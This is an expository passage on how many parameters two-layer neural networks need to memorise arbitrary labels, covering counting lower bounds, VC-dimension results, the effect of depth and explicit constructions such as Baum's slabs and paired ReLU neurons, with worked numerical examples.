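# How many parameters a two-layer network needs to memorise arbitrary labels, and what this means for training guarantees

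## Networks, labels and the count of equations

The memorisation problem in neural network theory is to find how many adjustable numbers, or parameters, a network needs to reproduce any labels on a fixed set of training examples. Each example pairs an input, such as an image written as a list of pixel values, with a label, such as a price or the name of a category. The problem goes back to the 1960s. A two-layer network can memorise the labels with roughly one parameter per label value, but most proofs that ordinary training finds such a network require many more parameters.

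### The network

A two-layer network with one output computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of these numbers with its own weights $w_j$, adds a bias $b_j$, and applies a fixed activation function $\psi$. The network multiplies each neuron's value by an output weight $v_j$ and adds the products. If every example has $K$ label values instead of one, each $v_j$ becomes a list of $K$ numbers and the network has $K$ outputs.

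Each hidden neuron has $d$ input weights, one bias and $K$ output weights, so a network with $m$ hidden neurons has $P=m(d+K+1)$ parameters. With $K=1$ this is $md+2m$, the count in *Memory capacity of two layer neural networks with smooth activations* (Madden and Thrampoulidis, 2024).

Three activation functions recur in this subject. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is $\max(0,t)$, so a ReLU neuron is "on" where its weighted sum is positive and outputs zero elsewhere. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a smooth S-shaped curve running from $-1$ to $1$. The threshold function jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. The activation must be nonlinear. If $\psi$ is linear, the whole network is a linear map, and Madden (2024), in *Interpolation with deep neural networks with non-polynomial activations*, points out that a linear map cannot fit typical data. Polynomial activations also limit the network, though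 less severely, because a network built from a degree-$k$ polynomial is itself a polynomial of degree $k$ however wide it gets. Theorems in this area either exclude polynomials or require a high enough degree.

Some parameters in a ReLU network are redundant. Doubling $w_j$ and $b_j$ while halving $v_j$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues (2020), in *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks*, fix every output weight at $+1$ or $-1$ without reducing the set of functions the network can represent. This removes one parameter per neuron from the count, which is a small correction when $d$ is 20 but a large one when $d$ is 1.

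### Memorising as solving equations

A network memorises $n$ examples when its parameters satisfy $f(x_i)=y_i$ for every $i$. The inputs and labels are fixed, and the parameters are the unknowns. If each label consists of $K$ numbers, there are $nK$ equations in $P$ unknowns. *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) also applies this count to classification, where each label is a list with a 1 in the position of the right class and 0 elsewhere.

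If the equations were linear in the unknowns, counting equations and unknowns would almost settle whether the network can fit every choice of labels. A linear system of $nK$ equations has a solution for every right-hand side exactly when its rows are independent, which requires at least $nK$ unknowns. But a network's equations are nonlinear, because unknowns appear inside $\psi$ and are multiplied together.

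A small case shows what can go wrong. Take two ReLU neurons and three one-dimensional inputs, $-2$, $0$ and $2$. There are six parameters and three equations. For the labels 2, 3, 1 a solution exists:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+6)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1).$$

The first neuron gives 2, 3, 4 and the second subtracts 3 from the last value. The labels $1,-1,1$ have no solution. A single neuron's contribution never changes sign, so one neuron must be negative to produce the $-1$ in the middle, and the other must be positive at both ends. A ReLU neuron that is on at $-2$ and at $2$ is on everywhere between, so the positive neuron's contribution at 0 is the average of its two end values. The negative neuron has a concave graph, so its contribution at 0 is at least the average of its own end values. The output at 0 is therefore at least 1, the average of the two end labels, and cannot be $-1$.

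The same argument shows that the network cannot fit any three labels whose signs alternate, and checking the other cases shows that it can fit all the rest. So a network with twice as many unknowns as equations still cannot fit two of the eight possible sign patterns.

Counting equations can also overestimate how many parameters are needed. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall the textbook example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$. This family has one parameter, yet it can produce any pattern of signs on any number of suitably placed inputs. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, note that with a saw-shaped activation function, a constant number of neurons can fit typical data to any fixed accuracy. Some continuous curves, such as Peano's, pass through every point of a square, so one unknown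 can solve two equations. Madden and Thrampoulidis assume a continuous derivative in their impossibility theorem to exclude such maps. Counting therefore does not establish that $P\approx nK$ is the right threshold for ordinary networks. That requires proving both that about $nK$ parameters are enough and that substantially fewer are not.

### Loss, gradient descent and the Jacobian

Nobody solves these equations by hand. Training replaces them with a single quantity to minimise, most simply the squared loss

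$$L(\theta)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together. The loss is zero exactly when the network has memorised the data. Gradient descent starts from some $\theta_0$, usually random, and repeats the step $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\nabla L(\theta_t)$, with a small step size $\eta$.

The Jacobian $J$ contains the derivative of each output on the training set with respect to each parameter, so it has $nK$ rows and $P$ columns. If $e$ is the vector of current errors (outputs minus labels), the chain rule gives $\nabla L=J^{\top}e$.

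Go back to the two neurons with labels 2, 3, 1, and start training from $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. The outputs are 3, 2, 3, the errors are $1,-1,2$, and the loss is 3. With columns in the order $w_1,b_1,v_1,w_2,b_2,v_2$, the Jacobian is

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&-2&1&3\\0&1&1&0&1&1\\2&1&3&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The blocks of zeros come from neurons that are off. For example, the first neuron is off at $x=-2$, so small changes to its parameters do not affect the output there. One step with $\eta=0.05$ moves the outputs to about 2.52, 1.61 and 1.91 and cuts the loss to 1.51. The middle output moves away from its label because the three examples share parameters and the larger error at $x=2$ has more influence on the step.

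The three rows of this Jacobian are independent, which means that some small change of the parameters can push the outputs in any direction. The tangent kernel $JJ^{\top}$, here a 3-by-3 matrix, measures how comfortably. Its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda$ is about 1.45, and in general

$$\lVert\nabla L\rVert^2=e^{\top}JJ^{\top}e\;\ge\;\lambda\lVert e\rVert^2=2\lambda L.$$

While $\lambda$ stays above zero, the gradient can be zero only if all the errors are zero. Liu and colleagues build their convergence theory on this inequality. They also note that $\lambda$ is zero everywhere when there are fewer parameters than equations, because a matrix with $P$ columns has at most $P$ independent rows.

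### A solution may exist and training may miss it

Gradient descent can fail to find the exact fit that six parameters allow for the labels 2, 3, 1. If both neurons start equal to $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x/8)$, the outputs are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and the loss is 0.75. Both neurons are on at all three inputs and stay on under any small change of the parameters, so the outputs of every nearby network also lie on a straight line. The starting line is already the best straight-line fit to these labels, so the gradient is exactly zero and gradient descent never moves. At this point the Jacobian has only two independent rows.

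Montanari and Zhong distinguish between whether a memorising setting of the parameters exists and whether training finds one, and the second question is harder. An existence proof may use the labels to place each neuron by hand, in positions that no training run would reach. For example, Montanari and Zhong say that gradient-based training is unlikely to produce the economical ReLU network that Bubeck and colleagues construct. In a threshold network, gradient descent cannot move the first-layer weights even when a memorising setting exists, because the derivative of the threshold function is zero everywhere except at the jump.

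Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* that standard optimisers often settle in minima where the network fits far fewer examples than it has parameters. An existence theorem shows how small the network in a training guarantee could conceivably be, but not that gradient descent works at that size.

### Real labels, class labels and the word "arbitrary"

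Memorisation theorems that look similar can prove quite different things, depending partly on whether the labels are real numbers or classes. Fitting a real label requires an equality, $f(x_i)=y_i$, whereas fitting a class label, say $+1$ or $-1$, requires only that the output have the right sign, an inequality that leaves slack. A network that can fit all real labels can also fit all class labels, because $+1$ and $-1$ are real numbers. The converse fails, and Montanari and Zhong stress that proofs for class labels rely on slack that real labels do not allow.

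A single neuron without a bias has $d$ weights, so it can match at most $d$ real labels in general. Tom Cover proved in 1965 that the same neuron, used as a classifier, fits random $\pm1$ labels with high probability up to nearly $2d$ examples and fails with high probability beyond that. At $d=20$ that means roughly 40 class labels against 20 real ones. With more than two classes, the size of the network needed can also depend on the number of classes, $C$. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) cites a construction for evenly spaced inputs in which the square of width times depth grows like $n\log C$. Such a bound does not apply to real labels, which have infinitely many possible values.

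"Arbitrary" has three meanings in this literature. The strongest is every labelling. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, state their theorem this way, for every real-valued function on every set of $n$ distinct inputs, and *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026) uses a similar definition. A weaker meaning is almost every labelling, where any exceptions have zero volume in the space of labels. Madden's capacity definition is of this type. The weakest meaning is that labels drawn from a stated distribution can be fitted with high probability, as in Cover's result. The two-neuron network above cannot fit every labelling, or even almost every labelling, because it cannot fit the alternating sign patterns, which have positive volume. If its three labels are drawn independently from a bell curve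 centred on zero, it can fit them with probability exactly three quarters.

The inputs must at least be distinct, because no function can give the same input two different labels. Many theorems also assume general position, meaning no accidental linear dependence. Bubeck and colleagues define it as no hyperplane containing more than $d$ of the points, which in the plane means that no three points lie on a line. Inputs drawn independently from a continuous distribution satisfy this with probability one. The memory capacity of a network is the largest $n$ for which it can fit arbitrary labels on typical inputs.

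### Why anyone cares about fitting nonsense

In the mid-2010s, Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary networks on arbitrary labels. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with a random class, and did not retune the networks. One was a two-layer ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons. Its inputs were images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, so $d=2{,}352$. It had 1,209,866 parameters, about 2.4 for each of the 500,000 label values (ten per image).

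It reached 99.34% accuracy on the random training labels. On test images it scored 10.61%, where guessing gives 10%. The same network trained on the true labels reached 100% in training and 50.51% on the test images. Looking only at the training scores, one could hardly tell which run had learned something about pictures and which had stored a list. (Accuracy asks only that the right one of ten outputs be the largest, so this is a class-label result and falls short of solving 500,000 equations.)

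Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that if training could reach only a simple class of functions, training on random labels would have left large errors, and it did not. The experiment therefore undercuts the obvious reply that training reaches only a small, simple part of what a large network could express. Researchers still dispute what to conclude about learning in general. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that there was never a paradox, because much older and simpler models also fit noise perfectly and still predict well on structured data, and long-standing theory accounts for this. That dispute concerns prediction on new examples, as does the related finding that test error can fall again as networks grow past the point of fitting their data.

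Zhang and colleagues observed that networks remain easy to optimise on random labels, with training time rising only by a small constant factor. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) concludes that a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about generalisation. A proof that gradient descent reaches zero training error on any labels applies equally to labels without a pattern, so it cannot by itself explain why the network does well on new data.

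### A running example

We will compare theorems using one example with $n=1{,}000$ inputs, each a list of $d=20$ numbers drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Each input has one real label, so $K=1$ and there are 1,000 equations. Every hidden neuron adds 20 weights, a bias and an output weight, so a network with $m$ hidden neurons has $P=22m$ parameters, and its Jacobian has 1,000 rows and $22m$ columns.

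For example, a network with 100 hidden neurons has 2,200 parameters, and its overparameterisation, the ratio $P/(nK)$, is 2.2. If it can fit the labels exactly, it can typically do so in infinitely many ways. Liu and colleagues calculate that these solutions form a curved surface of dimension $P-nK$, which is 1,200 here.

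## Why too few parameters cannot fit arbitrary labels

With the $n$ inputs fixed, each setting of the $P$ parameters produces one table of $nK$ outputs, so the network defines a map $F$ from $P$-dimensional space into $nK$-dimensional space. The network can memorise exactly the label tables in the range of $F$. If $P<nK$, these tables have zero volume, just as a curve in a room has no volume.

### The reachable labels have no volume

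The proof only requires the network's outputs to be a locally Lipschitz function of its parameters. This means that for any bounded region of parameter space, there is a constant $\Lambda$ such that moving the parameters a distance $r$ within the region changes the outputs by at most $\Lambda r$.

Take a cube of side 1 in parameter space and cut it into small cubes of side $\varepsilon$. There are $\varepsilon^{-P}$ of them. Two points in the same small cube are at most $\sqrt P\,\varepsilon$ apart, so $F$ sends the small cube into a box of side $\Lambda\sqrt P\,\varepsilon$ in the space of outputs. That space has $nK$ dimensions, so the boxes have a total volume of at most

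$$\varepsilon^{-P}\,(\Lambda\sqrt P\,\varepsilon)^{nK}=(\Lambda\sqrt P)^{nK}\,\varepsilon^{\,nK-P}.$$

If $P<nK$, this shrinks to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. Countably many cubes of side 1 cover the whole parameter space, and a countable union of sets of zero volume has zero volume. So $F$ misses almost every table of labels.

Networks with smooth activations are locally Lipschitz in their parameters. ReLU networks are too, because their outputs are polynomials in the parameters while the pattern of on and off neurons stays fixed, and the polynomial pieces join continuously. The argument does not apply to Peano's square-filling curve, which is continuous but not locally Lipschitz.

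Madden and Thrampoulidis reach the same conclusion through Sard's theorem, a standard result about smooth maps. A parameter setting is critical if the Jacobian there has fewer than $nK$ independent rows. Sard's theorem implies that the set of outputs at critical settings has zero volume, and every setting is critical when $P<nK$. Their condition is $m(d+2)<n$ for one output and $m(d+K+1)<nK$ for $K$ outputs. Madden proves that fewer than $nK$ parameters are also too few for deeper networks with smooth activations. Neither result covers ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* covers ReLU with a dimension argument similar to the one above.

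In the running example, 45 hidden neurons give 990 parameters for 1,000 equations, so width 45 fails. Width 46 gives 1,012 parameters and passes this test.

The theorem holds for every choice of inputs, so choosing the inputs carefully does not help. It covers almost every labelling. One exception is the all-zero labelling, which any network can fit. If the labels come from a continuous distribution, a network below the barrier fits them with probability zero. The theorem does not rule out fitting labels of $\pm1$, because the $2^n$ possible lists of signs themselves have zero volume.

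Threshold networks, whose outputs are not continuous in the hidden weights, do worse. On $n$ fixed inputs, the hidden layer can produce only finitely many tables of zeros and ones. Once the table is fixed, the outputs depend only on the output weights, and linearly. With $K=1$, the reachable label lists therefore lie in finitely many subspaces of dimension at most $m$, regardless of the number of hidden weights. The network then needs $m\ge n$ to fit almost all real labels, which in the running example means 1,000 neurons and 22,000 parameters. Sontag's *Remarks on Interpolation and Recognition Using Neural Nets* shows a similar gap for worst-case inputs when the network also has an output bias. In that setting, $k$ threshold neurons can approximately fit real labels on any $k+1$ points and no more, while $k$ neurons with a continuous S-shaped activation can do so on at least $2k-1$.

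### Solving for the output layer first

The same inequality comes out of a different calculation, which shows how much of the work falls on the hidden layer. Write $H$ for the $n\times m$ matrix of hidden-neuron values on the training inputs, $V$ for the $m\times K$ matrix of output weights and $Y$ for the $n\times K$ table of labels. Memorising means solving

$$HV=Y.$$

For fixed hidden weights, this is a linear system in $V$. It has a solution exactly when every column of $Y$ lies in the space spanned by the columns of $H$. If $m<n$ and the columns of $H$ are linearly independent, that space has dimension $m$, so each column of $Y$ must satisfy $n-m$ linear conditions to lie in it. The $K$ columns of $Y$ must therefore satisfy $K(n-m)$ conditions in total, none of which involves $V$.

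Only the hidden weights are left to satisfy them. Without biases there are $md$ of these, so counting requires

$$md\ge K(n-m),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m(d+K)\ge nK.$$

A bias adds one unknown per hidden neuron, so the left side becomes $m(d+K+1)$, which is $P$. In the running example, a network of width 45 has 945 hidden weights and biases to satisfy 955 conditions, while one of width 46 has 966 to satisfy 954. At $m=n$ no conditions remain, and the output layer alone can fit any labels if the columns of $H$ are independent.

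For ReLU this count is slightly too generous, because the rescaling redundancy wastes one parameter per neuron. To remove it, scale every neuron's weight-and-bias vector to length 1 and let the output weights absorb the factor. The free parameters then form a space of dimension $m(d+K)$. The covering argument applies to that smaller space, so a ReLU network with biases needs

$$m(d+K)\ge nK.$$

In the running example the condition becomes $21m\ge1{,}000$, so ReLU networks of width 46 and 47 fail as well, even though the network of width 47 has 1,034 parameters for 1,000 equations. The correction matters more on one-dimensional inputs. Two ReLU neurons on five points of a line have six parameters for five equations, but only four effective parameters, so they can fit almost no list of five real labels.

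*Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) connects this kind of correction to an older practice of treating all parameter settings that give the same function as a single point. The resulting space was known in one early work as the neuromanifold. Tanh has no rescaling symmetry. Flipping the signs of all of a tanh neuron's parameters or swapping two neurons leaves the function unchanged, but these symmetries are discrete and remove no dimension, so the bound for tanh stays at width 46.

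### Enough parameters and still no fit

Having $P\ge nK$ is necessary but does not guarantee a fit. The rank of the output table, meaning its number of linearly independent columns, can also prevent one. The outputs are $HV$ and $H$ has $m$ columns, so their rank is at most $m$. Almost every table of real-valued labels has full rank, the smaller of $n$ and $K$, so a network with fewer hidden neurons than both $n$ and $K$ cannot fit it, however many input weights the network has.

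With $n=1{,}000$, $K=500$, $d=10{,}000$ and $m=48$, the network has $48\times10{,}501=504{,}048$ parameters for 500,000 label values. It also passes the test from the previous calculation, since its 480,048 hidden weights and biases exceed the 476,000 conditions. But it cannot fit typical labels, because its outputs have rank at most 48 and the labels typically have rank 500. The $1{,}000\times500$ matrices of rank at most 48 form a set of dimension $48\,(1{,}000+500-48)=69{,}696$, so the network's outputs cover at most about a seventh of the 500,000 dimensions needed to fit arbitrary labels.

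Most of the hidden weights are redundant here. They affect the training outputs only through each neuron's values on the 1,000 training inputs, and 10,001 weights per neuron are far more than enough to control those values. The rank condition requires at least 500 neurons, which means 5.25 million parameters, or 10.5 per label value. For $K\le n$, the rank condition is stricter than the parameter count roughly when $d+K$ exceeds $n$. With a single output, it requires only one neuron.

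This obstruction does not apply to class labels either. Suppose a network has 500 outputs, one per class, and the correct class's output must be the largest. We can assign each class its own point on a circle centred at the origin. If two hidden values give the coordinates of the correct class's point, and each output is the inner product of those values with its own class's point, then the correct output is always the largest and the table of outputs has rank 2.

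Polynomial activations run into a limit that no width removes. With $\psi(t)=t^2$ and no biases, the network computes

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,(w_j\cdot x)^2=x^{\top}Ax,\qquad A=\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,w_jw_j^{\top}.$$

The matrix $A$ is symmetric, so it has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries, which is 210 at $d=20$. The outputs on 1,000 inputs therefore lie in a fixed subspace of dimension at most 210, however many neurons the network has. Twenty neurons are enough to produce every symmetric $A$, because $A$ splits into at most twenty terms of this form, one for each eigenvector. Each further neuron adds 21 parameters but doesn't let the network compute any new functions. Biases add linear and constant terms, which raise the limit to 231.

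A slightly higher degree removes the problem. At $d=20$, a cubic activation without biases spans 1,540 dimensions, more than enough for the 1,000 labels. Madden and Thrampoulidis state the condition for a pure power $t^k$ as $\binom{k+d-1}{d-1}\ge n$, and note that cubic activations satisfy it for 100,000 inputs of 100 coordinates. Under such conditions, known constructions for networks with one output come within a factor of about two of the parameter count.

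### Coming close with two parameters

A set of zero volume can still come arbitrarily close to every point, as the rational numbers do on a line. So the theorem rules out an exact fit but gives no positive lower bound on the error.

For an activation that oscillates forever, the error can be as small as one likes. Sontag notes that if the numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are rationally independent (no combination with whole-number coefficients vanishes), the lists

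$$(\sin\gamma x_1,\ \dots,\ \sin\gamma x_n)$$

come arbitrarily close to every list of numbers between $-1$ and $1$ as $\gamma$ varies. An output weight $v$ stretches that range to any size. Two parameters are then enough to approximate any 1,000 real labels to any accuracy, although the lists they reach exactly form only a two-dimensional surface.

This trick does not work for ReLU networks. The set of outputs a ReLU network can produce is described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, and adding the limit points of such a set does not raise its dimension. So below the barrier, almost every table of labels lies at a positive distance from this set. The same is true for tanh networks, but the proof needs a deeper result, Wilkie's theorem on the exponential function.

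With sine, the parameters still need enough digits to specify the labels. If two parameters must reproduce any list of 1,000 labels to one decimal digit each, there are $10^{1000}$ possible lists. The pair must therefore take at least $10^{1000}$ different values, which requires about 1,000 digits between them. In effect, the labels are stored in the digits of $\gamma$.

This kind of counting also proves the barrier for networks on a computer, where each weight and label has a fixed number of bits $B$. A fixed architecture with $P$ parameters can produce at most $2^{PB}$ different tables of outputs, and there are $2^{nKB}$ possible tables of labels. If the network has to reproduce every table bit for bit, then $P\ge nK$. The proof works for any activation, including sine and threshold functions, and for networks of any depth.

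### Class labels and the position of the inputs

A fixed set of inputs has only finitely many possible class labellings, so the standard measure here is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, rather than volume. A network shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every pattern of plus and minus signs on them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. One favourable set is enough for the VC dimension, but memory capacity requires success on typical inputs, so it cannot exceed the VC dimension, as Vershynin (2020) observes in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*.

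Harvey, Liaw and Mehrabian (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that a ReLU network with $P$ weights and $L$ layers has VC dimension at most of order $PL\log P$. Since $L$ is fixed for two-layer networks, they need at least order $n/\log n$ parameters to fit every pattern of $n$ signs. Fitting class labels instead of real-valued labels therefore reduces the number of parameters a two-layer network needs by at most a logarithmic factor, up to a constant.

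That factor can matter a good deal at moderate sizes. In the running example, Cover's counting formula shows that one ReLU neuron can split the 1,000 inputs into on and off in at most about $2^{139}$ ways. Once the split is fixed for all $m$ neurons, the outputs are linear in $21m$ unknowns, and the same formula bounds the number of sign patterns they can produce. The total is at most about $2^{965}$ for four neurons, which is short of the $2^{1000}$ patterns required, and about $2^{1173}$ for five. This count therefore rules out widths up to 4 for class labels, compared with 47 for real labels, but it does not show that five neurons suffice.

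A much stronger bound holds if the network has to succeed wherever the inputs lie. Sontag distinguishes between fitting all labellings of at least one set of inputs of a given size (the best case), nearly every set (the typical case) and every set (the worst case). For example, straight lines in the plane can separate any three points in all eight ways unless the points are collinear, but they can never separate four points in every way. The largest number of points they can handle is therefore 3 in the best and typical cases and 2 in the worst case.

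For neural networks, the best and typical values can differ widely. *Shattering All Sets of K Points in 'General Position' Requires (k-1)/2 Parameters* (Sontag, 1997) proved that for suitable families of analytic functions with $P$ parameters, some open region of input sets of size $2P+2$ contains no set that the family shatters. Every open region contains sets in general position, so a network with too few parameters still fails when the inputs are assumed to be in general position. *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2024) gives the consequence for networks of any depth with ReLU or similar activations, which is that a network needs at least $(n-1)/2$ parameters to fit arbitrary class labels on every set of $n$ distinct inputs, or even on every set in a dense collection of such sets. In the running example, this bound excludes width 22, which has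 484 parameters.

So for class labels, too, the number of parameters must grow in proportion to $n$ if the network has to work on almost all inputs. But the open region where a small network fails may be so small that random inputs rarely land in it. Siegel therefore studied how close together the inputs must be allowed to be for this requirement to hold. If the minimum distance is exponentially small in $n$, a ReLU network that can fit any two-class labels on every permitted set of inputs needs at least $n/6$ parameters.

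Siegel's proof places $T$ equally spaced points on a line, chooses $n/2$ neighbouring pairs, and labels each pair plus, minus. There are roughly $T^{n/2}$ ways to choose the pairs, apart from factors that do not depend on $T$. A given network's output changes sign only a limited number of times along the line, so each sign pattern on the full set of $T$ points can match only a limited number of these choices. The number of patterns the network can produce must therefore grow like $T^{n/2}$. A bound on the signs of polynomials limits that number to a power of $T$ proportional to $P$. When $T$ is exponentially large, the powers of $T$ dominate the other factors, so $P$ must be at least of order $n$. Although there are only two labels, the network also has to store where the label changes, which takes more digits the closer the points can be.

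### What depth changes

With real labels, a deeper network can use fewer neurons but not fewer parameters. Two hidden layers of $\sqrt n$ neurons have $n$ weights between them, and Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers*, showed that three-layer ReLU networks with a width of order $\sqrt n$ can memorise most datasets of $n$ points. For smooth activations, Madden's lower bound on the number of neurons grows like $\sqrt{2nK}$. Memorising 1,000 real labels on one-dimensional inputs takes at least 1,000 parameters at either depth. A smooth two-layer network therefore needs at least 334 hidden neurons, because each adds only three parameters. For a network with two hidden layers, Madden's lower bound is 45 neurons, and about twice that number, plus a constant, is enough.

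Eric Baum asked in 1988 whether depth gives threshold networks a similar saving on class labels. Vershynin showed that the answer is almost entirely yes, up to logarithmic factors, for inputs of length 1 separated by a minimum distance. Threshold networks need some such condition because $m$ first-layer neurons can divide a line into at most $m+1$ segments, and no later layer can give different labels to two inputs in the same segment.

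With class labels and separated inputs, depth can also reduce the number of parameters needed. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* gives the clearest comparison, for ReLU networks with $L$ hidden layers of width $W$ and inputs of fixed dimension. Such a network has about $W^2L$ parameters when $L$ is at least 2.

| Labels | Inputs | Size required, in order of magnitude | Parameters |
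|---|---|---|---|
| Any real numbers in an interval | Any distinct points | $W^2L\approx n$ | $n$ at every depth |
| A fixed number of classes | At least a fixed power of $1/n$ apart | $W^2L^2\approx n$, up to logarithmic factors | $n/L$ |
| A fixed number of classes | Possibly exponentially close | $W^2L\approx n$ | $n$ at every depth |

The middle row allows the largest saving in parameters when the network is very narrow and very deep. In *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021) constructed a network of width 12 that memorises $n$ separated inputs with about $\sqrt n$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. General VC bounds show that no ReLU network can do this with substantially fewer parameters.

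Their network works like a lookup table. It projects the inputs onto a line, keeping them at least 2 apart, and divides them in order into about $\sqrt n$ groups of about $\sqrt n$ inputs each. For each group it stores two very long whole numbers as weights. One contains the positions of the group's inputs, written in binary one after another, and the other contains their labels in the same order. The middle layers give each input its group's pair of numbers. The remaining layers extract the digits a few at a time, compare each stored position with the input's position, and output the matching label. Each extraction step takes only a few neurons, but the steps must happen in sequence, so the network must be deep.

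The network has fewer weights, but each needs about $\sqrt n$ bits, so it still stores about $n$ bits in all. Vardi and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with $P$ parameters of $B$ bits each has a VC dimension of at most order $PB+P\log P$. That bound must be at least order $n$ for the network to fit every labelling of $n$ points. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the network therefore needs at least order $n/\log n$ parameters, however deep it is.

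The saving also requires a large $n$. At $n=1{,}000$, the leading term in the construction's depth, $\sqrt{n\log n}$, is about 83, and a full layer of width 12 has 156 parameters, so the deep network would almost certainly be larger than a two-layer network that fits the same labels.

This method cannot fit arbitrary real labels exactly, because a real number can have infinitely many digits to store. Vardi and colleagues can fit bounded real labels to within an error $\epsilon$ by treating small intervals as classes, with a network whose size grows with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Siegel notes that networks with piecewise polynomial activations again need order $n$ parameters to fit exact labels from any infinite set, even the whole numbers. The 2026 width-and-depth bounds show that the required size grows gradually with the number of classes $C$, reaching order $n$ parameters at every depth once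 $\log C$ is of order $n$.

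## Networks built to memorise with close to the minimum

A two-layer network needs at least about $nK$ parameters to fit arbitrary real labels, by a parameter-counting argument. With a single output and typical inputs, known constructions use about twice that many, provided the weights can be very large.

### One neuron per example

The simplest construction gives every example its own neuron. It uses a direction $u$ in which no two inputs have the same projection $u\cdot x_i$, and numbers the inputs in increasing order of projection. Neuron $j$ computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x-t_j)$, where the threshold $t_j$ lies between the projections of inputs $j-1$ and $j$, so the neuron outputs zero at all earlier inputs and a positive value from input $j$ onwards. The output weights can then be found one at a time. The weight $v_1$ fits the first label, $v_2$ corrects the output at the second input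 without changing the output at the first, and so on.

This network can fit every real labelling on any distinct inputs. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues used it to prove their 2016 theorem. Because all the neurons share one direction, the network is specified by only $2n+d$ numbers. That is 2,020 in the running example, compared with 22,000 parameters for an ordinary network of width 1,000. *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks* (2026) proves that networks with a shared direction can also fit several outputs exactly, for a broad class of continuous activations, if the output layer is unrestricted.

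Bubeck and colleagues show that one hidden neuron per example is enough for any activation that is not a polynomial. A neuron with weights $w$ and bias $b$ produces a list of $n$ values, one per input. When the activation is not a polynomial, the lists from all choices of $w$ and $b$ span $\mathbb{R}^n$, so some $n$ of them form a basis. The neurons that produce those $n$ lists make up the hidden layer, and the output weights are the coordinates of the label list in that basis.

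For some inputs, a two-layer ReLU network needs almost as many neurons as there are inputs. If the inputs lie on a line, the output of a network with $m$ ReLU neurons bends at most $m$ times along that line, while labels that alternately rise and fall over $n$ points need at least $n-2$ bends. Fitting such labels to 1,000 inputs on a line therefore takes at least 998 neurons, even if each input has 20 coordinates. Yun and colleagues use this kind of count to prove that two-layer networks with piecewise linear activations need a width proportional to $n$ in the worst case. Constructions with fewer neurons therefore assume something about the inputs, usually that they are in general position.

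### Cutting out $d$ examples at a time

Before 1988, the known constructions for two-class labels used $n-1$ threshold neurons. Eric Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) reduced this to $\lceil n/d\rceil$ for inputs in general position.

For any $d$ inputs from the smaller class, some hyperplane passes through all of them, and general position lets us choose one that misses every other input. We place the boundaries of two threshold neurons parallel to this hyperplane, one just on each side of it. The difference between the two neurons' outputs is 1 in the thin slab between the boundaries and 0 elsewhere. The smaller class has at most $n/2$ members, so about $n/(2d)$ slabs cover it, and each slab uses two neurons. In the running example that means at most 500 inputs, 25 slabs and 50 neurons. If the smaller class is the one with label 0, the network subtracts the slabs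 from a constant 1, which requires an output bias or one more neuron. Bubeck and colleagues state the count as $n/d+3$ to allow for this and for rounding.

For some inputs in general position, no threshold network can memorise every labelling with fewer neurons. One example places the 1,000 inputs on the curve $(t,t^2,\dots,t^{20})$, with labels that alternate along it. A hyperplane crosses this curve at most 20 times, because the crossings are roots of a polynomial of degree at most 20. The network's output can change only where the curve crosses a neuron's boundary, and it has to change 999 times. With 49 neurons there are at most 980 crossings, so the network needs at least 50 neurons.

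### Real labels from pairs of ReLU neurons

A pair of threshold neurons gives all the inputs in a slab the same value, so it cannot fit $d$ different real labels. Bubeck and colleagues replace the constant value with a linear function, which they obtain from two nearly equal ReLU neurons:

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}\big((u+\delta q)\cdot x-b\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x-b)}{\delta}.$$

If $\delta$ is small enough, both neurons are on at the same training inputs. The difference is $q\cdot x$ at those inputs and zero at the others. Because ReLU is piecewise linear, the expression equals the derivative of a neuron with respect to its weights, in the direction $q$, at every training input.

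Subtracting a second pair, with its boundary on the far side of the slab, confines the linear function to the slab. The four neurons give $q\cdot x$ inside the slab and zero at every other training input. Fitting the $d$ labels in the slab means solving $q\cdot x_i=y_i$, a system of $d$ linear equations in the $d$ coordinates of $q$.

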